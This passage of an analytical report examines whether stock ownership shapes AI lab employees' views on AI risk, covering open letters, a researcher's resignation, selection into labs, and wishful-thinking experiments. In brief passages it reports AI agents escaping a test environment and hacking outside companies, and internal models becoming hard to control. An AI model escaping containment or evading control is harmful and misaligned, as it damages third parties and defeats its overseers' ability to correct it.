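| Google staff | 5 (Google DeepMind only) | 191 (whole company) |
| Meta staff | 0 | 62 |
| Leaders of these companies | None | Several, including Anthropic's chief executive |

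The numbers at Anthropic and OpenAI were more than 80 times higher in July. Hiring explains little of this, because Anthropic's workforce grew less than sixfold even over the longer period from the end of 2024 to September 2026.

Much of the difference may come from what each statement asked for. A ban on superintelligence would stop the labs from building something that several of them openly hope to build, so an employee who signed in October was publicly opposing her employer's strategy, while an OpenAI employee who signed in July was agreeing with her chief scientist. Someone could sensibly have signed the July statement and refused to sign the October one without any change of opinion.

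Events between the two statements may also have changed opinions. Axios listed several disclosures that could have alarmed staff. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

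The request, the executives' support and the news were all different by July, so we can't determine from the two totals how much each mattered. Putting the October statement to the same employees again in July would have helped.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher at Anthropic, signed the July letter. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September he announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

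Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told the Axios reporter Madison Mills for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that employees there have to stay for six months before they own any. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Even with an ordinary grant, leaving when he did would have been expensive. If Coxon's grant was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, two more months at work would have earned him the first six months' worth, or $500,000. Someone who was only mildly worried, or who mainly wanted attention, would have had a strong reason to wait. The timing therefore makes it more likely that Coxon was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right.

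Coxon resigned fearing that the pressure to race would eventually make Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he told Mills that he had not seen it do so.

Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI. At a Stanford event on 9 November, his interviewer asked whether this undermined his credibility. NDTV reported that Coxon agreed the stock was "blood money" and that he could take the moral high ground by giving it up, but said, "I like money, bro." He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that a few days later, after ridicule on social media, he committed to giving the full value to AI safety organisations. He did not specify which.

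Coxon's OpenAI stake is useful evidence because he owned it when he denounced the company, although many people saw this as hypocrisy. The stake would probably lose value if his warnings persuaded governments to restrict the labs, but it did not stop him from becoming alarmed or speaking out. It might have made him less alarmed than he would otherwise have been. His later pledge, like those of Anthropic's founders, weakens his interest in the share price but doesn't remove it.

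His case also fits the idea that equity affects who leaves, since he could quit Anthropic without losing his OpenAI stock. Mills noted that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If people wait for their shares to vest before they resign, they may have changed their minds long before anyone hears about it.

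Not all worried employees think they should resign. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he was not sure resigning had been the right decision, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He did not rule out going back. An employee with the same fears could reasonably stay to do that research, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how many staff are worried.

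Other employees leave because of doubts unrelated to catastrophe. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he had concluded that the AI labs were tremendously overvalued. He still held about $700,000 of OpenAI equity, so a financial stake does not always make people believe in the company. But Ho may not be typical, because reporters are more likely to write about shareholders with surprising opinions than about contented ones with the same stake.

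### What unnamed employees told reporters

Within days of Coxon's announcement, The New York Times reported that AI workers at several companies were discussing the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners. The article, republished in The Irish Times, relied on a dozen unnamed employees. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Nine said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do.

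A few employees did speak publicly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10%, Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". All three had signed the July letter, as had Coxon, so the letter, the resignation and the September posts partly reflect the views of the same people and are not fully separate evidence. Some workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

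Some of the change may have been in what employees said rather than what they believed. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee told colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, described "a bit of a dam break" after a long period when people were scared of seeming too extreme.

In November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026). Her sources said that these models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

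In reply, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

Mills had more than two dozen sources but did not name the employees, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out. Readers can't tell how much stock they owned, what work they did, or whether they had already signed the July letter. Two dozen people would be about a quarter of 1% of the roughly 10,000 staff at the two companies, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. They may well be right that many of their colleagues are worried, but they were giving their impression rather than a count.

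At least the Anthropic employees among them had probably not cashed out when they spoke. Many of the company's staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, so bad publicity could still cost them money. Anthropic's shares fell below the IPO price for the first time on the morning of Mills's report, though this may have been a coincidence and the price soon recovered. But someone who talks anonymously alongside two dozen others can expect to have little effect on the share price individually.

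### Why wealth and worry could rise together

Staff became more outspoken as their companies rose sharply in value. Exame reported that Anthropic's tender offer in April valued it at $350 billion. By May it was valued at $965 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and its IPO in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If wealth simply made people less worried, Anthropic's employees should have become calmer over those months, but there is no sign that they did.

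But the same technical advances could have increased both employees' wealth and their worry. A model that can find hidden flaws in widely used software, or write most of a lab's code, makes the lab more valuable and gives its staff more to fear. Worry could then rise along with the share price even if owning shares made employees less worried than they would otherwise be.

Suppose 20% of a lab's staff were very worried at the start of the year, and the year's events would have raised this to 60% if none of them had owned stock. If their equity kept the figure down to 45%, it lowered the figure by 15 percentage points. But an observer would see only the rise from 20% to 45% while the shares soared, and could easily conclude that equity had no effect.

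The events of 2026 count against the much stronger claim that people with a fortune in AI stock can't recognise the danger. Hundreds of employees at companies with valuable stock signed the July letter, as did some very rich founders. But most signatories gave up so little by signing that we can't tell how strongly they felt.

Money may also have made it easier for employees to speak out. According to Exame, more than 600 OpenAI employees shared $6.6 billion in a single stock sale in 2025, an average of about $11 million each. Someone with that much money depends less on her job, so she might now sign her name to a letter she would once have signed anonymously, even if she is no more worried than before.

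None of this evidence covers employees who kept quiet. Nearly nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed the July letter on launch day. Some may be unworried about AI, and others may be as frightened as Coxon but waiting for their shares to vest.

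## How selection shapes the views of lab staff

Every lab employee, whether or not they signed the July letter, applied for the job, received an offer, accepted it and stayed. People with certain views may be more likely to get through each stage. If so, lab staff's views will differ from those of other researchers even if nobody changes their mind after joining.

Most stages of selection probably favour people who think powerful AI is coming soon, but selection could make staff either more or less worried about catastrophe. Direct evidence of either effect is scarce, since labs don't publish what their applicants believe.

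### Who applies

People rarely devote a career to something they expect to fail. AI Impacts built on this idea in an analysis of AI forecasts written long before lab employees held stock worth billions. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Those who expect fast progress from the start are more likely to enter the field and, once in it, to work on AGI. Experts would then forecast earlier dates than a random group of people with the same knowledge.

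AI Impacts looked for this pattern in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions. The median researcher working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers as a whole also seemed to expect it sooner than people outside the field. But the statements made since 2000 include only 13 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, so a few unusual people could have moved either median.

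AI Impacts cautioned that expertise could explain the difference, since people who work on AGI may know something that other researchers don't. They may also have drifted towards wishful thinking after they started. AI Impacts suggested that selection accounts for at most the full two-decade difference, because most other plausible causes push forecasts in the same direction as selection. That limit could be too low if expertise makes people more sceptical, since selection would then have to offset the scepticism as well as produce the difference. The analysis covers only how soon people expect AI, not how worried they are about it.

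Even a weak preference for optimists can produce a noticeable gap. In a hypothetical pool of qualified researchers, each person has one score for optimism about AI and another for inclination to join a lab. The second score combines everything that makes a person likely to end up at a lab, from curiosity to willingness to move to San Francisco. Both scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people score between −1 and 1. The correlation between the scores is 0.3, so optimism explains only 9% of the variation in inclination to join. The 10% of the pool with the highest inclination join a lab.

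1. On a bell curve, the top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The height of the curve at that point is 0.1755, and dividing this by the share who join (0.1) gives the joiners' average inclination, 1.755.
2. With a correlation of 0.3, each extra standard deviation of inclination goes with 0.3 of a standard deviation of optimism. The joiners' average optimism is therefore 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.526, or about 0.53 standard deviations above the pool.
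3. The whole pool averages 0, so the other nine-tenths must balance the joiners. Their average is −0.526 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = −0.058.
4. The gap between joiners and non-joiners is 0.526 + 0.058 = 0.584, or about 0.58 standard deviations.

If the pool's forecasts of when AGI will arrive had a standard deviation of ten years, the joiners would expect it nearly six years sooner than the non-joiners, even though nobody in this example owns any stock. The most optimistic tenth of the pool would supply about 22% of the joiners, and the most pessimistic tenth only about 3%. The two groups would still overlap a great deal, and a random joiner would be more optimistic than a random non-joiner only about two times in three.

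The 0.3 is an invented value for the correlation between optimism and the underlying inclination to join. If it were instead the correlation between optimism and the yes-or-no fact of having joined, the gap would be a full standard deviation. If worry about catastrophe, rather than optimism, had a correlation of 0.3 with the inclination to join, the joiners would be 0.53 standard deviations more worried than the pool.

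### People who join because they are worried

Some people apply to labs because they are afraid of what the labs are building. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, told readers in 2023 that a job at a leading lab might be the best way for some of them to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It argued that a careful company at the front of the field could do a lot of good, and that labs needed more people working on safety and on protecting models from theft. A worried employee could also influence colleagues, report wrongdoing or resign. But it warned that some lab jobs could be very harmful, especially those that speed up AI development.

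It also advised some readers not to take these jobs, including people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure, and people who could not afford to leave. If readers followed this advice, some lab employees would be both more worried about AI risk than average and harder to sway with money. Measuring the effect of equity on those employees would then understate its effect on everyone else.

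Former employees describe the same motive. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises *New York Magazine* interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to this account, they had known about the dangers before joining, and some joined because of them, but their trust in the companies and their leaders changed. We can't infer from eight people who quit and agreed to an interview how common this is among staff, but their accounts show that a worried employee may have been worried before joining.

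People who fear AI disagree about whether to join AI labs. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that safety research there helps companies turn their models into products. He also thinks a reputation for safety helps labs recruit idealistic people to make AI more capable. One commenter replied that if worried people stay away, the labs will fill the same jobs with people who care less, and shared beliefs among staff will shift accordingly. The commenter even favoured worried people taking jobs that make AI more capable, because colleagues may find it easier to dismiss a warning from the safety team than one from an engineer.

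Social status may also affect who applies for which job. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley and that this discourages impressionable young people from choosing safety work. She thought technical safety research was better protected from the stigma, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had warned about the risks. This is a reporter's judgement without figures to support it. If she is right, some people who might have become worried safety specialists are instead working to make AI more capable.

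Labs probably differ in how many worried people they attract. Coxon, who worked at two of them, wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He was at Anthropic for such a short time that his comparison is only an impression. It fits the company's origins, though, since its founders would have attracted others who shared their fears. If a survey combined the two companies, the average level of worry could be typical of neither.

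### Who gets an offer

A lab could also end up choosing people with convenient beliefs without anyone planning it. The forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues this with a deliberately crude example, in which a company must either take a 10% chance of destroying the world or accept the certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so it takes the chance. Most of its employees would object if they knew the risk was 10%, but they don't, and their estimates vary.

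Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten equally able candidates estimate it at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 24%. Their average is correct. If only those who put the risk at 5% or less are willing to work at an AI lab, or seem keen enough to get an offer, the lab hires the first three, whose average is 2.3%. All three are honest, and nobody has pressed them to change their minds. They can reassure each other because everyone they work with gives a low number.

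Even if the recruiter never asks about catastrophe, a preference for enthusiasm or "culture fit" could have the same result if enthusiastic people tend to give lower estimates of the risk. The post lists other ways a company could act against its employees' wishes, such as hiring people who are too shy to object, or dividing information so that no team sees the whole danger. It presents these as possibilities, and says the overall effect inside real labs could even favour responsible behaviour.

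An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao agreed that selection was "very real" but thought much of it came from the candidates' side, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Leogao also guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not regard extinction from AGI as a serious prospect, and that perhaps most did not really take AGI seriously either, since for most people a job is just a job. If so, the typical OpenAI employee may have no firm opinion on AI risk, rather than a convenient one.

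Another commenter thought that employees might accept the risk even if they judge it accurately. A researcher might believe that her lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but that the company that would replace it has a 15% chance. She could then want her lab to stay ahead without underestimating the danger. The commenter was unsure how often this reasoning is mistaken, but found it worrying that people at so many labs believe it about their own employer, since they can't all work for the most responsible one.

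The selection argument can become impossible to test. If a lab's hiring criteria turn out to be neutral, a critic can always propose a subtler mechanism, as the post's author acknowledged in the discussion. Researchers could test for selection by the employer by asking applicants for their risk views through an outside organisation, then comparing those who got offers with equally qualified applicants who did not. Finding no difference would count against selection by the employer, but not against self-selection, because the test leaves out people who never applied.

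### Who accepts an offer paid in stock

Stock is worth more to people who believe in the company. If two candidates receive identical offers, and one expects the shares to triple while the other expects them to stay flat, the first will value the offer far more. A lab that pays heavily in stock will therefore tend to hire people who believe in it.

*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) examines why many ordinary American companies gave options to middle managers in the late 1990s. These managers had almost no influence on the share price and took on a lot of risk by holding options. The paper tests three explanations: options might make people work harder, attract optimistic employees, or discourage people from leaving.

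Researchers used a 2000 survey of companies that offered options to most of their staff. For each of 216 firms, they added up what a typical middle manager's salary and options cost the company. Then they calculated what the manager would have to believe about the share price to prefer that package to the same amount in cash.

A manager who expected the shares to rise by 10% a year would have preferred cash to options at three of the four firms studied in detail, whether the manager had an ordinary dislike of risk or was more comfortable with it. But a manager who was fairly comfortable with risk and expected a rise of 25% a year would have preferred the options at all four, and at 205 of the 216 firms overall. Expecting 25% a year, which adds up to 144% over four years, is less extravagant than it sounds, because the firms' shares had risen by much more than 25% on average in 1999.

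Oyer and Schaefer rejected the idea that firms grant options to make people work harder. At one large firm, this explanation would hold only if the options led each manager to produce an extra $63,500 of value a year through effort that cost the manager the equivalent of about two cents. Each manager would also have needed about $22,600 a year to compensate for the options' risk. If such valuable effort were that easy, the firm could surely have found a cheaper way to reward it.

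They could not rule out retention as an explanation, because unvested options usually gain value in a boom, just when competitors are making attractive job offers. In a separate sample of 798 listed companies, broad option plans were more common at small firms and those with volatile share prices, which fits both retaining staff and attracting optimists. Nobody asked the managers how they expected the share price to move. So the study shows that moderate optimism would have been enough to make the options attractive, but not that the people who accepted them were optimists.

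Bergman and Jenter (2005), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, pointed out a gap in the theory. Someone who believes in a listed company can buy its shares and work somewhere else. The company gains nothing by paying her in stock, since it could give her cash and let her invest it. Stock pay saves the company money only if employees prefer its options to the shares they can buy themselves, or if the market is overpricing the shares.

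They then looked at 2,171 listed companies between 1992 and 2003, using past share performance as a sign of employees' likely enthusiasm. Companies in the top fifth for the previous year's returns granted options worth an average of $21,155 per employee, compared with $7,850 in the bottom fifth. A few very generous companies raised these averages, but the medians also differed, at $2,838 and $1,116. Grants per employee fell by about 60% in the three years after the stock market peak of 2000, when enthusiasm had presumably faded.

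Companies with more cash also tended to grant more options, which counts against the view that firms use options because they can't afford salaries. Bergman and Jenter concluded that employees' enthusiasm for options was an important reason companies granted them. Their evidence is indirect, however. When a company's shares have soared, its staff may be optimistic, but rivals may also be trying to hire them, so retention could again explain some of the pattern.

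The gap that Bergman and Jenter identified is much smaller at a private lab. Before Anthropic's IPO in November 2026, a researcher who believed in the company could not buy its shares on an exchange, and for most people a job there was probably the most realistic way to get them. The same is still true of OpenAI. Paying in stock may therefore have sorted lab applicants by belief more strongly than it sorted middle managers at listed companies in the 1990s.

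People can expect a lab's share price to rise without believing that AI is safe. Suppose a lab offers candidates a stock grant worth $4 million at today's price. One candidate thinks there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe will make the grant worthless before she can sell, but expects the shares to triple otherwise. To her the grant is worth 80% of $12 million, or $9.6 million. A second candidate sees no danger but expects the price to stay flat, so he values the grant at only $4 million. A third candidate, who expects the shares to triple and sees no danger, would value it at $12 million, so believing that AI is safe also makes the grant more attractive. But expectations about how fast AI will advance and how profitable it will be matter far more in this example, so stock pay should select most strongly for those views.

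### When belief comes before the stock

Some people may want lab stock because they expect AI to leave everyone without such stock powerless. *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes a theory popular in Silicon Valley that superintelligence will enrich the people who build and fund it and make everyone else unemployable. Sun, who has interviewed frontier lab researchers off the record, told Qureshi that one of their motives was to secure a place among those it enriches. Others were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, or thought it was coming whatever they did.

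People who expect AI to cause greater upheaval may try harder to get stock in a lab, by joining early or choosing shares over cash. A survey could therefore find that employees with more stock expect more upheaval, even if owning the stock had not shaped their expectations.

Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, is an example of how hard it can be to tell whether an employee's views or equity came first. In an interview days before the IPO, he said that "pretty much all humans will become permanently unemployable", and he put the chance of AI taking over at less than 50%. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable” After Its IPO*, pointed out that Lin had a financial interest in making AI sound powerful, which is a fair reason for caution. But someone who already held these views would also have had a good reason to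 join Anthropic and accept its stock, and the interview doesn't show when Lin formed them.

The underclass motive may also be rarer than the talk about it suggests. Kantrowitz considered why the former technology chiefs of Instagram, Box, Adept and Workday gave up senior titles to become ordinary members of Anthropic's technical staff. He thought the simplest explanation was that the technology was improving quickly and the company's revenue growth was even more impressive. Sun interviewed friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, and she did not report how many had the motive.

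### Who stays

Some of the most worried employees leave. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that humanity might not survive the transition to AI agents smarter than any person. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, also in February 2026, because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would push the company to manipulate its users. Resignations over principle therefore don't always remove people who fear extinction.

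Even a modest difference in departure rates can change the mix of views at a lab within a few years. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 employees, 300 are very worried about AI risk. If 20% of the worried group and 10% of the others leave each year, and the lab hires nobody, 154 worried employees and 510 others remain after three years. The worried share falls from 30% to 23% without anyone changing their mind. If the departure rates were reversed, the share would rise to 38%.

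Other worried employees stay, including key Anthropic staff who publicly endorsed Coxon's warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A few weeks after that report, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a revolt within their own companies.

Prominent outsiders have given worried lab employees opposite advice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* sets out a plan for those who prefer to stay. It argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave together, their company would have to negotiate. If most worried employees took Bengio's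 advice, surveys of lab staff would show less worry, whereas staying to organise could make the same level of private fear much more visible.

Companies also affect who stays. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that labs are afraid their staff will come to see them as the "bad guys", because this would make it harder to hire and keep people. That gives managers a reason to listen to worried employees, or at least to appear to. But a company can also remove people. Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after accusing them of leaking information about its experiments, and that the accusations now seem to be false.

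The OpenAI employee who replied to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* thought that people who care a lot about catastrophe often become very stressed and leave. The employee also guessed that highly capable people who care mainly about money leave after a few years to retire or start companies. If both guesses are right, long-serving staff include fewer of the most worried people and fewer of those most influenced by money. Researchers who studied only long-serving staff might find that equity has little effect on views because the people it affected most had already sold their shares and left.

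Moves between labs can also change each lab's average estimate of AI risk without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three OpenAI employees put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 12%, and three Anthropic employees put it at 15%, 20% and 25%. The averages are 6% and 20%. If the OpenAI employee who said 12% moves to Anthropic, both averages fall, to 3% at OpenAI and 18% at Anthropic.

Outsiders also hear from only some of the people who leave. According to Huxiu, companies may let departing employees keep their vested equity only if they agree not to disparage the company. An employee who leaves on those terms is no longer included in surveys of current staff and may never criticize the company publicly.

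## How equity could change what its holders believe

Equity can change its holders' beliefs only if owning it changes how they handle evidence. Psychologists and economists have suggested several ways this could happen. Experiments provide some support, but their results conflict, and the sums involved were tiny compared with a lab employee's stake.

### From a stake to a belief

Ana can't read every internal report, and her stake could influence which ones she chooses. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) describes an experiment on legal disputes in which some participants played the plaintiff and others the defendant. Everyone had a reason to predict the judge's award accurately, yet the plaintiffs predicted a higher award than the defendants did. Mayraz points out that they may simply have concentrated on the arguments for their own side while preparing, and then remembered those best.

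People can also test unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. Suppose Ana receives five reassuring safety reports and five alarming ones, and two in each group have a serious flaw. If she checks only the alarming reports, she rejects two and is left with five reassuring reports and three alarming ones. A colleague who reviewed her two rejections would find both justified.

Memory may add to the effect. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, note that people who remember good outcomes more easily will also think them more likely in future. But their theory is mainly about the pleasure of anticipation. Someone who expects to be rich next year enjoys the thought today, which gives her a reason to overestimate her chances. Brunnermeier and Parker assume this happens unconsciously, so Ana could not rule it out by examining her own motives.

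Some of these pressures would exist without any stock. Brunnermeier and Parker cite an older model, by George Akerlof and William Dickens, in which workers play down the hazards of their jobs to avoid living in fear, and may then fail to invest in safety equipment. A lab employee paid only in cash could play down the dangers of AI for the same reason, which would be part of the job effect. Mayraz also discusses a study in which people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it. This may have been because they wanted the money or because they wanted to think of themselves as good judges of horses. Likewise, anyone who has accepted a lab's offer has some pride at stake in that decision, whether or not she owns shares.

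### A simple model

Suppose the evidence Ana has seen supports a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would make her stock worthless. Expecting to keep the stock is comforting, but believing something that doesn't fit the evidence has a cost. In a simplified model in the spirit of Brunnermeier and Parker's, she settles on the belief q that makes this expression as large as possible:

aW(1 − q) − (c/2)(q − p)²

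- W is the value of her stake, in millions of dollars.
- p is the probability of catastrophe that her evidence supports.
- q is the probability she comes to believe.
- a is the comfort she gets from each million dollars she feels certain of keeping.
- c is the personal cost of being wrong.

The first part is her comfort, which rises as q falls. The second part is the cost of error, which depends on the square of the distance between q and p, so small errors cost very little. If q rises slightly, comfort falls at the rate aW and the cost changes at the rate c(q − p). At the best q the two effects cancel out, so −aW − c(q − p) = 0, which gives:

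q = p − aW/c

If Ana's stake is $10 million, with a = 1 and c = 100, she settles on 0.20 − 10/100 = 0.10, or 10%. Her comfort is then 9 and her cost is 0.5, for a net of 8.5. If she had kept to the 20% that the evidence supports, her comfort would have been 8 and her cost 0, for a net of 8. If she had gone all the way to 0%, her comfort would have been 10 and her cost 2, which is also a net of 8.

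The values of a and c are invented, but there are reasons to think c is small for most employees. Ana's belief about catastrophe hardly affects whether one happens. Suppose a more accurate belief would lead her to act in ways that reduced the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million. Even if avoiding a catastrophe were worth $1 billion to her, the accuracy would be worth only $100. If thousands of her colleagues are in the same position, each loses little by being wrong, but together their errors could make the company much less careful.

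Mistaken beliefs should have worse consequences for someone who decides whether to release a model, though that person probably owns more stock as well. The consequences should also be worse when employees rely on the belief at work. An engineer who overestimates what next month's model will do soon finds out and may waste weeks of effort. We might therefore expect equity to distort estimates of distant catastrophe more than short-term technical forecasts.

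Vague evidence also makes self-deception easier, and the evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is far from clear. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) derive a formula of nearly the same form as this one. Its equivalent of c combines the reward for accuracy with the mental effort of believing something against the evidence, which they assume is greater when the evidence is clearer.

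### What the experiments found

Mayraz tested wishful thinking on 145 Oxford students. Each student saw 12 charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price at a later date, between £4,000 and £16,000. In half the sessions, students played farmers, who earned more if the price was high. In the other half, they played bakers, who earned more if it was low. In the standard version, farmers gained £1 in real money for each £1,000 the price was higher, and bakers gained £1 for each £1,000 it was lower. An accurate prediction earned up to another £1. The students could not affect the price, and both groups saw the same charts.

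The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', a difference of just under 4% of the possible price range. This excludes 13 students who admitted to shading their predictions; with them included, the difference was £390. The difference was larger for the charts that students found most uncertain (£635) than for the others (£269), which is consistent with the simple model.

But the result for accuracy bonuses did not fit Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. Mayraz calculated that, under their theory, raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 should cut the bias to a fifth of its size, but the bias did not fall.

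Mayraz prefers a model in which the consequences of error do not affect the bias, and a stake multiplies the odds a person assigns to each outcome. If Ana's stake halved the odds she assigned to catastrophe, a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) would become odds of 1 to 8, or about 11%. Doubling her stake would halve the odds again, to 1 to 16, or about 6%. If this model is right, even people whose mistakes have very serious consequences could be biased.

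The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether the size of the stake matters. When Mayraz halved the students' stakes in two sessions, the difference between farmers and bakers was £260, compared with £495 in the other sessions, but there were too few students to tell whether the smaller difference was due to chance. Each session also contained only farmers or only bakers, so the experiment in effect compared 12 groups of students. Because Mayraz analyzed each student as a separate case, the results may be less certain than the reported statistics imply.

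In a modified replication, *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) found the opposite. They gave 20 price charts to 181 people online, and the bakers' predictions were $427 higher than the farmers', so both groups leaned towards the outcome that would hurt them. Only farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic. The paper describes payments of $8 for taking part and $10 for an accurate prediction, so participants' pay may not have depended on the wheat price, which would make this a weaker test of a financial stake. In a separate experiment, Huseynov and colleagues found that cattle producers were optimistic when predicting bull prices, but that the bias disappeared when they received more information about the animals.

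Other evidence also goes against wishful thinking. *Good News and Bad News are Still News* (Coutts, 2017) found that people gave more weight to bad news than to good when they revised their beliefs in several settings with different stakes.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest the conflict may arise because people deceive themselves more to escape fear than to enjoy hope. In four experiments, 1,114 participants identified patterns on a screen, such as which way a striped patch was tilted. One of the two possible patterns could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants identified the safe pattern correctly 78.1% of the time, but the threatening one only 69.8% of the time.

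In a fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same possible payouts, described to half of them as losses and to the rest as gains. Those in the loss group started with £16 and could lose 50p at a time. They were about 14 percentage points less accurate on the patterns that meant a loss. The others could gain 50p at a time and were about 5 points less accurate on the patterns that meant a gain. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that some people in the gain group were hedging by reporting that they had not seen the winning pattern, so that they could collect the accuracy bonus if they turned out to have missed the gain.

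This suggests that equity may influence employees' beliefs more once they think of it as theirs. Before her options vest, Ana might see them as a possible gain. After the IPO, she can check their value every day, and bad news could reduce money she already counts as her own.

Two other results don't fit the simple model well. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made participants more anxious but did not significantly increase the bias. Raising accuracy bonuses up to 200-fold reduced the bias only in a task where participants could get better evidence by working harder, and only among some of those who did. If lab employees are similar, rewarding them for accurate risk estimates would help only if they could get better evidence.

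These experiments all involved small sums and lasted about an hour, whereas lab employees may hold millions of dollars of stock for years. The experiments make it plausible that a stake can distort beliefs, but we can't use them to estimate how many percentage points to add to Ana's 5%.

### When the shareholder would die too

Extinction would kill Ana as well as wipe out her stock, and she presumably values her life more than $10 million. Ben has the same reason to hope for survival. If that hope strongly affected beliefs, nearly everyone would put the chance of extinction close to zero, and Ben would not say 20%. Adding some stock to what Ana already stands to lose may therefore not change her estimate much.

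Extinction would make Ana's $10 million worthless whether she held it in shares or in cash. The equity effect is the difference between holding stock and holding cash of equal value, so fear of losing the money can't produce an equity effect on her estimate of extinction risk.

Stock could still affect that estimate indirectly. If Ana put the risk at 20%, she would find it hard to oppose rules that slowed her lab and cut its share price, and she might question whether she should work there at all. A lower estimate would make it easier to oppose the rules and keep her job. Disasters short of extinction also affect stock and cash differently. If an accident led governments to shut down her lab, her shares would collapse, but she would still have her cash.

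The model also exaggerates the influence of great wealth, because in it the hundredth million is as comforting as the first. A common correction is to measure wealth on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. If Ana has $1 million in other savings, a $10 million stake multiplies her wealth by 11 and a $100 million stake multiplies it by 101. The natural logarithms of these multiples are 2.4 and 4.6, so ten times as much stock has less than twice the pull. If the smaller stake lowered her estimate from 20% to 10%, the larger one would still lower it to about 1%. That drop seems too large given how many wealthy lab founders publicly worry about AI, so the true effect is probably weaker than in the example or levels off sooner.

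### What an equity effect should look like

The table shows which way we would expect each risk view to move if employees came to believe what is good for their shares.

| Risk view | Expected effect of owning lab stock | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Expect faster progress, especially in products that sell | Progress so fast that governments intervene could hurt the shares |
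| Chance of catastrophe | Give a lower estimate | Everyone wants to survive, with or without stock |
| Desired pace | Oppose a slowdown by their own lab alone | A slowdown that binds every lab might protect the leader |
| Trust in labs | Trust their own lab more, but not its rivals | People also join labs they already trust |

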